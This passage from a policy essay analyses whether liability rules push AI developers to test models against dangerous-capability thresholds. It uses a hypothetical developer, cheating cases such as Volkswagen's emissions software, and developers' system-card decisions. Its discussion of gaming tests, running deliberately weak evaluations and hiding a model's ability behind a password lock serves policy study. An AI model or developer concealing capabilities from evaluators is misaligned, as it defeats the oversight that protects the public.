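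The doctrine of wilful blindness partly corrects this. The *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that if ignorance always excused people, they would have a clear incentive to commit crimes without knowing it, and that courts use the doctrine to counteract that incentive. If *q* were 0.6 and courts treated Larkfield's ignorance as knowledge, releasing without testing would lose 20 on average, while testing would earn 38. But the doctrine requires belief in a high probability, so it would probably not cover a developer that put the chance at 0.3.

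The penalty would have to exceed about 2,130, more than four times its present level, before a developer gained by running a full test. Raising it that far is a poor solution because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a life sentence cannot be quadrupled. Increasing the chance of conviction for a developer that did not test, from 5% to just over 21%, would give the same incentive. An offence of recklessness could do this if juries were willing to convict.

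In the calculation, prison counts as a sum of money and Larkfield cares only about average outcomes. An executive might fear even a small chance of prison far more than the company fears the equivalent fine, and would then have a stronger incentive to test than the one calculated here.

### Why manufacturers choose ignorance

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether the threat of paying for harm leads people to learn about the risks they create. Strict liability leads them to obtain as much information as is best for society, according to the summary of his result in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

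The Larkfield example shows why. Suppose a release above the threshold causes average harm of *H*, and Larkfield always has to pay for it. An untested release is then worth 100 − 0.3*H* and a full test is worth 68, so testing is better whenever *H* exceeds about 107. Society also gains from the test only above that figure, because testing costs money and withholding Heron loses its benefits. Shavell found that the outcome under negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court looks at the decision not to find out or only at the precautions the injurer took.

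The result for strict liability assumes that injurers care only about averages, can pay for the harm and cannot escape liability for lack of evidence. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, disputes the last of these assumptions. American courts required people who fell ill to produce research showing that a product could cause their illness, and usually only the manufacturer could do that research. A manufacturer that did none was fairly safe from liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". One that tested its product risked giving plaintiffs the evidence they needed, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it in court. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and held the liability rules partly responsible.

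This objection applies to capability thresholds too. If Larkfield does not test Heron, the prosecution may be unable to prove that Heron had the ability or that the company knew about it. Strict liability removes only the need to prove knowledge. If the chance of conviction under strict liability were 0.4 whether or not Larkfield had tested, an untested release would be worth 40 and the company would test. But if weak evidence of Heron's ability kept the chance at 0.15 for an untested release, that release would still be worth 77.5, more than a full test.

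Wagner's argument concerns harms such as cancer, which can appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. It is weaker for harms that appear immediately. If somebody uses Heron on Larkfield's own servers to attack a hospital, the company's logs may identify the model, but if the attacker uses a downloaded copy, the hospital may never find out which model was involved. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this difference gives developers a perverse reason to prefer releasing models for download, the riskier option.

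Ramakrishnan also thinks the incentive not to test may be stronger for AI developers than for makers of cars or chemicals, because American regulators can order tests of those products. Ramakrishnan warns against treating AI companies as purely selfish, but sees no good reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### When companies must publish what they find

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that are not liable for harm and can choose whether to acquire information about their products' risks. Once a firm has the information, customers are better off if it must disclose it. But firms acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavourable findings. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society.

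Suppose Larkfield had to announce that Heron was above the threshold, and the announcement cost it 10 in lost sales of its older models. A full test would then be worth 65 instead of 68. The change is fairly small because the company was going to withhold Heron anyway. It would be much larger if the announcement also led customers or regulators to question the models Larkfield already sells.

An earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), reports the same result under negligence. Under strict liability, firms do not mind revealing what they know, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. A criminal offence that requires knowledge is closer to the negligence case, because a developer's own test results can help convict it. A disclosure rule for AI therefore also needs a testing rule.

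### A duty to test, and the cheap way to meet it

Suppose a legislature fines companies that release untested models, and inspectors catch half of these companies. The expected fine is half the statutory fine, so the statutory fine must exceed 49 to outweigh the 24.5 that Larkfield gains by not testing.

But Larkfield could also run a weak test, which costs 1 and detects only a third of the models that are over the line. There is then a 0.1 chance that the company finds a crossing and withholds Heron, and a 0.2 chance that it unknowingly releases a model above the threshold. The weak test is worth

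0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 500 − 1 = 84.

If the law accepts any test, Larkfield will choose the weak one. With a fine of 60 for not testing, an untested release is worth 62.5, a full test 68 and a weak test 84. The duty to test does some good, because Larkfield now catches a third of the crossings instead of none, but the public may believe it catches them all. A report that Heron passed could also help the company argue that it acted in good faith, which would make the weak test worth even more.

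To make the full test the best choice, the expected penalty for poor testing must exceed 16, the difference between 84 and 68. The fine must therefore exceed 32 if inspectors recognise half of all poor tests, or 80 if they recognise one in five. The fine for not testing must also stay above 49, or Larkfield could stop testing.

Recognising a poor test takes much more skill than noticing that a company has no test report. How well the fine works therefore depends heavily on the inspectors' skill and on whether they have any reason to please the company they inspect, which is a known problem in other industries.

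### What might make a developer test anyway

Companies do test dangerous products without a legal duty, so other incentives must sometimes outweigh the gain from not testing. The most obvious are the potential losses from civil lawsuits and a damaged reputation. For a full test to be Larkfield's best choice, these losses would have to average more than about 82 for every release above the threshold. If only one such release in ten led to harm that was traced to Heron, the loss in that case would have to exceed about 817. A large company with many other products could lose that much, but a start-up would go bankrupt first.

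Ramakrishnan gives an example of how bankruptcy weakens the incentive to take care. A developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it owns. A negligence rule gives it some reason, because a careful developer might escape liability.

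Lawsuits can also make thorough test records valuable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which the family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. A developer that expects this kind of dispute has a reason to test well. But Ramakrishnan warns that test records can prove that a company knew of a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Thorough records therefore help most when the results are good or the company acted on the bad ones.

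Customers may reward testing before anything goes wrong. If a clean result from a full test raised the value of releasing Heron by more than 35, Larkfield would run the test even if there were no fine. This works only if customers can tell a full test from a weak one. If they cannot, Larkfield is more likely to earn their trust with the weak test, because Heron passes it 90% of the time and the full test only 70%.

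Insurance can discourage or encourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that it may remove the incentive to learn about a risk, because an insured company that stays ignorant avoids the danger of discovering that its product is in the expensive category. An insurer encourages testing if it charges less for tested models. If it covered fully tested models for nothing, it would have to charge more than 24.5 for an untested one, and it would need its own experts to recognise a weak test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's analysis does not cover non-monetary penalties, which people cannot insure against, so the threat of prison could still influence executives at a fully insured company.

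Whistleblowers could also make testing the better choice for Larkfield, if their evidence raised its chance of being convicted for an untested release to more than 21%. If nobody has tested Heron, employees cannot report what it can do, but they can report that a manager cancelled a test or told the team to use poor tools. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful for enforcing a rule against poor testing than for proving that a model crossed the capability threshold.

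Developers also want to advertise what their models can do. Larkfield cannot easily tell security firms that Heron is excellent at finding flaws in their networks while telling the government that it is mediocre at hacking. This pressure against understating a model's abilities is strong for hacking and automated AI research, where customers want the ability that the law forbids, but weak for biological weapons, because no legitimate customer wants help making them. Even with hacking, the most profitable result may be an impressive score just below the threshold.

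A developer also needs to know what it is selling, and whether the model is safe to run on its own computers. This gives it a strong reason to test when it can repair the problems it finds. Suppose Larkfield's engineers can remove the forbidden ability without reducing Heron's value. If the repair costs less than about 18, Larkfield does better by testing fully and making any necessary repair than by releasing Heron untested, even with no duty to test. A law therefore encourages testing if it lets companies sell repaired models, and discourages it if it requires them to destroy any model that crosses the threshold.

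### Leniency for developers that report themselves

Governments often offer lighter penalties to offenders who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* how this can save money without encouraging more offences. In their main model, people know whether they have committed a harmful act and care only about the average penalty, and investigations are always accurate. If an offender has a 40% chance of paying 500, the state can offer a guaranteed penalty of 200 for confessing. The offender loses nothing by accepting, and offending is no more attractive than before. The state can then spend its investigators' time on people who have not confessed.

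This would work if Larkfield knew it had released a model above the threshold, but a company that never tested has nothing to confess. Suppose Larkfield released Heron untested and is now deciding whether to run a full test. If it does nothing, its expected penalty is 7.5. If it tests and finds a crossing, it must withdraw Heron and lose future sales worth, say, 60. Even with complete immunity from punishment, the late test would cost it 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 20 on average, so it is better off not testing.

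Letting Larkfield keep selling Heron after a confession would be worse. If the penalty for confessing were 18, the company could test the model, report the crossing, pay 18 and carry on selling. It would have a reason to test, but the leniency scheme would let developers sell dangerous models for a small penalty.

Leniency is more useful when the offence is building or possessing a forbidden model, as in the British and American bills, because the company may already have committed it by the time it tests. If a developer still faced a 40% chance of conviction after finding that its model crossed the threshold and withholding it, a full test would be worth only 8. Immunity for reporting the result would restore that value to 68. The self-reporting scheme in ControlAI's draft could therefore remove a strong deterrent to testing, but it would not by itself persuade a purely self-interested company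 to test, because an untested release would still be worth 92.5.

The timing of a confession matters too. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl study offenders who learn more about their chances of being caught after committing a crime. Suppose Larkfield knowingly releases Heron and later learns that its chance of conviction is either 10% or 70%, each equally likely. If it can confess for 200, it will do so only when the chance is 70%, and its average penalty falls from 200 to 125. Feess and Walzl find that when every chance within the range is equally likely, the best discount shrinks as the chances vary more. With other distributions, some effects favour a larger discount. A government could end the offer once outsiders start testing the model, so that Larkfield could not wait for the university group to begin before deciding whether to confess.

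### Punishing poor testing and concealment instead

A legislature could replace the offence of crossing the threshold with a duty on developers to test properly and report the results truthfully, and let a regulator block any model above the threshold. As with an offence of skipping a required check, the prosecution would not have to prove exactly what Heron could do.

In the model, removing the original offence makes poor testing slightly more attractive, because Larkfield no longer risks the penalty of 500 when it unknowingly releases a dangerous model. An untested release is now worth 100 and a weak test 89, assuming Larkfield reports any crossing it finds. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 64 for not testing and 42 for testing poorly, so a single fine of 70 for either violation would be enough.

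Larkfield could also run a full test, hide a bad result and release Heron anyway. To prevent this, the expected penalty for concealment must exceed 100, the value of the release. If the chance of conviction is 40%, the penalty itself must exceed 250, which is half the penalty for the original offence. Punishing concealment without also punishing poor testing would achieve little, because a company that avoided full testing would have no bad result to conceal.

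| Rule | No test | Weak test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 500 for a crossing | 92.5 | 84 | 68 |
| The same, plus a fine of 60 for not testing | 62.5 | 84 | 68 |
| The same, plus a fine of 60 for no test or a poor test | 62.5 | 54 | 68 |
| No crossing offence; a fine of 70 for no test or a poor test, and a regulator that blocks models over the line | 65 | 54 | 68 |

The fines in the table are based on the assumption that inspectors catch half of all violations. If inspectors caught only one weak test in five, Larkfield would not test at all under the first rule and would choose the weak test under all the others.

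Wagner proposed a similar change for toxic products. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, the court would presume that its product had caused the victim's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found a low risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. A criminal court could hardly presume that an untested model was above the threshold, since the prosecution has to prove guilt. A separate offence of failing to test avoids this difficulty.

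Wagner also wanted a national checklist of required tests, so that judges would not have to settle scientific questions. A checklist suits chemicals better than AI, because laboratories have standard tests for chemicals, while a list of elicitation methods could soon be out of date. Ramakrishnan suggests a standard that would keep up with the industry. A developer that causes a catastrophe would face extra penalties if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. If the same idea were applied to testing before any harm occurs, Larkfield would have to match the tools and effort of its more careful rivals.

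Lower penalties might also make companies less hostile to outside research. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* summarises another article by Wagner, who argues that when the stakes are high, companies avoid producing incriminating information and pay to discredit public research. A developer facing a penalty of 500 has a strong reason to attack the university group's score of 83, but less reason if it ran the required tests and the law does not punish it for what they missed.

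One objection to punishing poor testing for its own sake is that the misconduct may not have harmed anyone. *Outrageous Fortune and the Criminalization of Mass Torts* (Nagareda, 1998) raises this objection about product lawsuits. If Larkfield barely tests Heron and Heron turns out to be harmless, the company has injured nobody. But the law already punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, because they risked other people's lives. The same reasoning can justify a fine for releasing a poorly tested model, though a life sentence would be much harder to justify.

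## Evidence from other industries that test their own products

Like Larkfield, carmakers, factory owners, pesticide companies and aircraft builders have run or paid for the tests that determined whether they met a legal requirement, and a bad result would have cost them money. Some cheated, as the economic theory predicts, and others found lawful ways to get a flattering result.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

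To sell a diesel car in the US, a manufacturer must test the car's exhaust under a published federal procedure and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2007 a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, took full effect. Volkswagen's engineers decided they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the limit and attract enough American buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company.

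They instead wrote software that recognised the speed pattern of the official test. When the software detected the pattern, it ran the emission controls fully and the car passed. On the road it turned the controls down, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was wrongly detecting a test during ordinary driving and leaving the cars in test mode, which strained the hardware. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check on the steering wheel, because nobody steers a car being tested on rollers. The company installed the new software in cars already sold and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

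Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions from three diesel cars on the road instead of in the laboratory, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and asked the company increasingly detailed questions. For more than a year, Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. They were still following a script for hiding the software in August 2015, when one employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently on the test rollers. By then the regulators were threatening to refuse approval for the next year's models.

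Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of about $11 billion for customers and an environmental fund. The total is roughly $26,000 for each of the 585,000 or so cars involved. The minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $17.1 billion, but prosecutors reduced it by about 20% for cooperation and then subtracted the $11 billion the company was already paying.

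Several employees went to prison. DW's *Detroit court* (2017) reported that James Liang, an engineer who had cooperated with investigators, received 40 months and a $200,000 fine, more than prosecutors had asked for. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the American office that dealt with regulators, received seven years. Fortune (2017) reported that a prosecutor at his sentencing hearing listed his chances to tell regulators the truth and said that "every time he chose to lie". By then, US prosecutors had charged eight people but still could not bring five of them to court. IAV, an engineering firm, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in a separate *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, so contractors can be prosecuted too.

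German courts have been slower. In May 2025, after a four-year trial, a court in Braunschweig sentenced the former head of diesel development, Jens Hadler, to four and a half years and another engineer to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Two more managers received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). The last large fraud trial was only about to start in late November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026).

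The German conviction of most interest to AI developers may be that of Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. He had not designed the cars, but he admitted letting sales continue after he realised they might be rigged, and in 2023 he received a suspended sentence of 21 months. An executive at Larkfield who kept selling Heron after reading the university group's results would be in a similar position.

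### Why prosecutors could prove the Volkswagen case

The software itself was strong evidence of intent. Volkswagen could offer no honest purpose for a program that checks whether the steering wheel is moving and cleans the exhaust only when it isn't. The engineers had also written about it, and one warned colleagues in a 2006 email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used in the American cars. A supervisor who heard the objections that autumn told the staff to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. About 40 employees later deleted thousands of documents. The company recovered many of them, and the deletions were a separate crime.

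The charges also suited the evidence. The crimes were lying to regulators and customers and destroying records, so prosecutors did not have to persuade a jury that the cars' emissions were above the legal limits. Volkswagen had signed a statement with each application and put a label on each engine, so prosecutors had many specific statements they could show were false. Because the company pleaded guilty, no jury had to weigh the technical evidence against it.

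If Larkfield fitted Heron with a password lock, a prosecutor could build much the same case as the one against Volkswagen, and this is the part of the Volkswagen story that applies best to AI. Somebody would have trained the lock into the model, and the training records would probably show when and on whose orders.

The road test transfers less well to AI. Volkswagen made excuses for the high readings, but a gram of nitrogen oxides is the same on the road as in a laboratory, and the law set a limit in grams per mile. The university group's score of 83 has no comparable unit. The law was also meant to limit pollution on the road, so driving there was the most realistic test possible, while Heron's testers have to rely on substitute tasks. The emissions researchers needed only a few cars and portable instruments, whereas a group that wants to test Heron without its safety filters needs Larkfield's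 permission.

Even with these advantages, the fraud lasted about nine years from the first design work to the final admissions. The cars were on sale for roughly five of those years before anyone published a road test. A developer that hides an ability in a model might replace the model several times in that period.

### Official fuel figures and real driving

Volkswagen broke the law, but European carmakers also lawfully improved their fuel figures for years. Until 2017, the official fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions of a new car in the European Union came from a laboratory test with generous rules. A manufacturer could run the test at up to 30°C, when an engine uses less fuel than in cold weather, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one it had measured. It could also prepare the test car to roll more easily than the cars it sold.

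The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official fuel consumption figures with drivers' own records and found that cars sold in 2001 used about 9% more fuel on average than the official figure, and those sold in 2015 about 42% more. Driving habits could hardly have changed enough in 14 years to explain the increase.

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021) studied the same gap using fuel-purchase records from drivers in the Netherlands. The gap widened sharply once European carbon limits and taxes made a low official figure valuable, which suggests that manufacturers were responding to the rules. Reynaert and Sallee also found that gaming the test was cheaper than building more efficient cars, and that manufacturers passed much of the saving on in lower prices. In most of the simulations, car buyers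 were better off even when they had believed the official figures.

That result should not be taken as reassurance about dangerous AI. The buyers gained, but the carbon limits existed to protect everybody else. If Larkfield games its hacking test and Heron is cheaper as a result, its customers may well be pleased, but the lower price does not help a hospital that somebody attacks with Heron.

A prosecutor could do little about the fuel figures, because the test rules allowed most of the choices behind them. Any law that makes an AI threshold clear by prescribing an exact test has the same problem. Suppose the rules allow a developer five to fifty attempts per task and one to four weeks of testing. Larkfield would choose five attempts and one week, and a court could not call that fraud.

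The EU replaced the test in 2017 and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. Using data from those meters, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, a clear improvement on the old test. But plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because the test is based on the assumption that owners charge the battery far more often than they do.

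AI regulators could copy the fuel meter only in part. Larkfield's logs would record what customers did with Heron, and a successful attack in the logs would be excellent evidence that the model can help carry one out. A year without one would prove little, because perhaps nobody skilled had tried. The fuel meter measures what the regulator wants to know because every driver burns fuel on every journey, but a model can have an ability that its users never draw out.

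### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside checks comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

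The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for two years. About half, randomly selected, came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

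The other factories kept the old system, and their audits were very unreliable. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than a proper set of measurements cost, so some auditors had probably not taken any. For particulate air pollution, the auditors reported that 93% of readings were within the limit, but the repeat measurements found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of their particulate readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a result kept the client legal without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

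Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the difference was not due to better auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate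 dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because the factories received them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The rules probably also depended on one another, because a factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if someone else pays the auditor.

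For AI, this is a reason to ask who selects and pays the auditors that laws such as Illinois's will require. An auditor whom Larkfield can replace next year has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the experiment had dozens of audit firms to draw on. Few organisations can test an advanced model properly, and some of them depend on developers for access or money.

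Repeat checks also reveal less about a model than about a chimney. If a second team reran Heron's 100 tasks with the same tools and number of attempts, it would catch invented results but not weak testing. To get auditors to try harder, a regulator would have to reward effort as well as accuracy, perhaps by paying a bonus if no later team could beat an auditor's score by much. Nobody has tried this at any scale, and auditors might respond by exaggerating what models can do.

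The cluster of readings just below the limit is a useful warning sign in a state with hundreds of factories, but much less useful where a handful of companies release a few leading models each year. Larkfield's score of 46 against a threshold of 50 might be suspicious, but a single score just under the threshold could easily be genuine.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules on laboratory records

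Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. The companies sent the results to government agencies as evidence that their products were safe. By the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test was one of the largest laboratories of its kind in the US.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of a long-term animal study of the painkiller naproxen. Inspectors went to the laboratory and compared its reports with the original records. Some animals were marked "TBD", which the inspectors learned meant "too badly decomposed", because they had died and rotted before anybody examined them. Other reports included results for work that the staff had not done.

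In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former officials of fraud. The judge declared a mistrial for the laboratory's former president, who was in poor health. The prosecution had to show that the studies had not happened as the reports described, and its main evidence was the laboratory's own notebooks. As with Volkswagen, it did not have to prove how dangerous the products were.

The longer-lasting result was a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which the FDA issued in 1978 and the EPA later adopted for pesticides. A laboratory must write down its plan before a study begins and put one named scientist in charge. It must keep the raw data, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. A separate quality assurance unit inspects the work, and government inspectors can examine the records.

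These rules would transfer to AI with few changes because they do not depend on an agreed measure of toxicity or anything else. Larkfield would have to register its test plan, name a person responsible and keep a record of every run, including those in which Heron lost its connection. If a manager cut the testing from four weeks to one, the records would have to show who made the change and why. An inspector could check all this without knowing how good Heron is at hacking, and making a false entry would be a familiar kind of crime.

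But a study can follow the rules and still be poor. Critics said this of some industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. The laboratories kept proper records but used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a carefully documented test with poor tools. With good records, a later reader could at least see which tools the staff had chosen and what else they had considered.

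### Boeing and the acquitted pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, relying on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died in total.

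A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The company did not tell the FAA about the slower response.

The criminal case was limited to what Boeing's technical pilots had told the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. In a January 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of these pilots had misled the officials about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to its airline customers. In return, prosecutors put the charge on hold.

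Prosecutors then tried one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner. In November 2016 he had noticed in a simulator that MCAS operated at lower speeds than the FAA believed, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he should have corrected the record and chose not to. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to the software, that the message described a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

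The company avoided a conviction too. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the two sides replaced the plea deal with a settlement worth more than $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November.

Volkswagen's engineers had to build something to cheat, and they described its purpose in their emails. At Boeing, the central failure was that information did not reach the people who needed it, and the most damaging message contained the word "unknowingly". Under-elicitation at an AI company would usually resemble the Boeing case more, because knowledge would be divided among employees, and a jury may be reluctant to punish one of them for what colleagues kept to themselves.

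Prosecution would be easier if the law specified which results a company must hand over. If Boeing had been required to report every simulator session in which a pilot reacted more slowly than the safety analysis assumed, it would have had to report the 2012 test, whatever Forkner knew. The law could similarly require Larkfield to report any trial, official or informal, in which Heron solved a task it failed in the official test.

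## The record so far: how AI developers have judged their own thresholds

AI developers have been judging their own models against their own thresholds since 2023, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first safety framework. They explain most of these decisions in system cards, which are reports released with new models. None of these decisions carried a risk of prison. A developer that found its model had crossed a threshold usually had to add safeguards before it could sell the model.

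### Acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse, before it had determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. That threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two main reasons for the decision. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

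Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists tests ranging from virology questions to a trial of whether Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In that trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

None of this proved that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the protections also applied when results were unclear. The company could remove them later if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

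OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out long tasks, as "High" in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's tests included virology troubleshooting and questions about practical laboratory know-how, and the company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. A month earlier, it had predicted that its coming models would reach the High level.

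OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions followed the same pattern. In November 2025 it judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but that a later model would soon cross it. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again without definitive evidence. In August it applied the same reasoning to Astra at the company's top level, "Critical".

Google DeepMind deals with doubt by setting a warning level below each threshold, which lets it prepare for a crossing without having to say that one has happened. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That November the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the cyber warning level but not the threshold itself.

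### Close to the line on new weapons

Anthropic has treated doubt differently in its later decisions, which concern a higher threshold. Its framework now has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require.

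In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. The company's *System Card* (2026) gives the results of five automated biology tests and the level at which the company would consider each result notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
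| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies | Succeeding for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of 57 skilled people | Passed |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

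Mythos 5's score of 0.77 was lower than the 0.81 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic investigated and found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks, and concluded that the model's relevant ability had not really fallen. A company determined to keep its model below the threshold could have reported the lower score without investigating, so this is some evidence of good faith. The finding also means that a model's writing habits can affect whether its score crosses a threshold.

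The strongest evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

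However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and had poor judgement. It sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified. The company also gave less weight to impressive test results, reasoning that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. That may be true, but a developer could use the same argument to discount almost any high score.

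Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2 but had not crossed it. Under the rule Anthropic described in 2025, a model that close would probably have counted as over the threshold, because the company could hardly have called it sufficiently far below. Anthropic still gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology research as a precaution.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later models. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and treated Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, as reaching only CB-1. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 decision rested mostly on tests run with people and asked for independent assessment.

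For Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The earlier figure of 72.5 came from a different exercise. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have put it over that threshold.

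A criminal court would need an answer to that question. Anthropic set levels in advance for its automated tests, but its decision depended more on how experts interpreted the human exercises.

### Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

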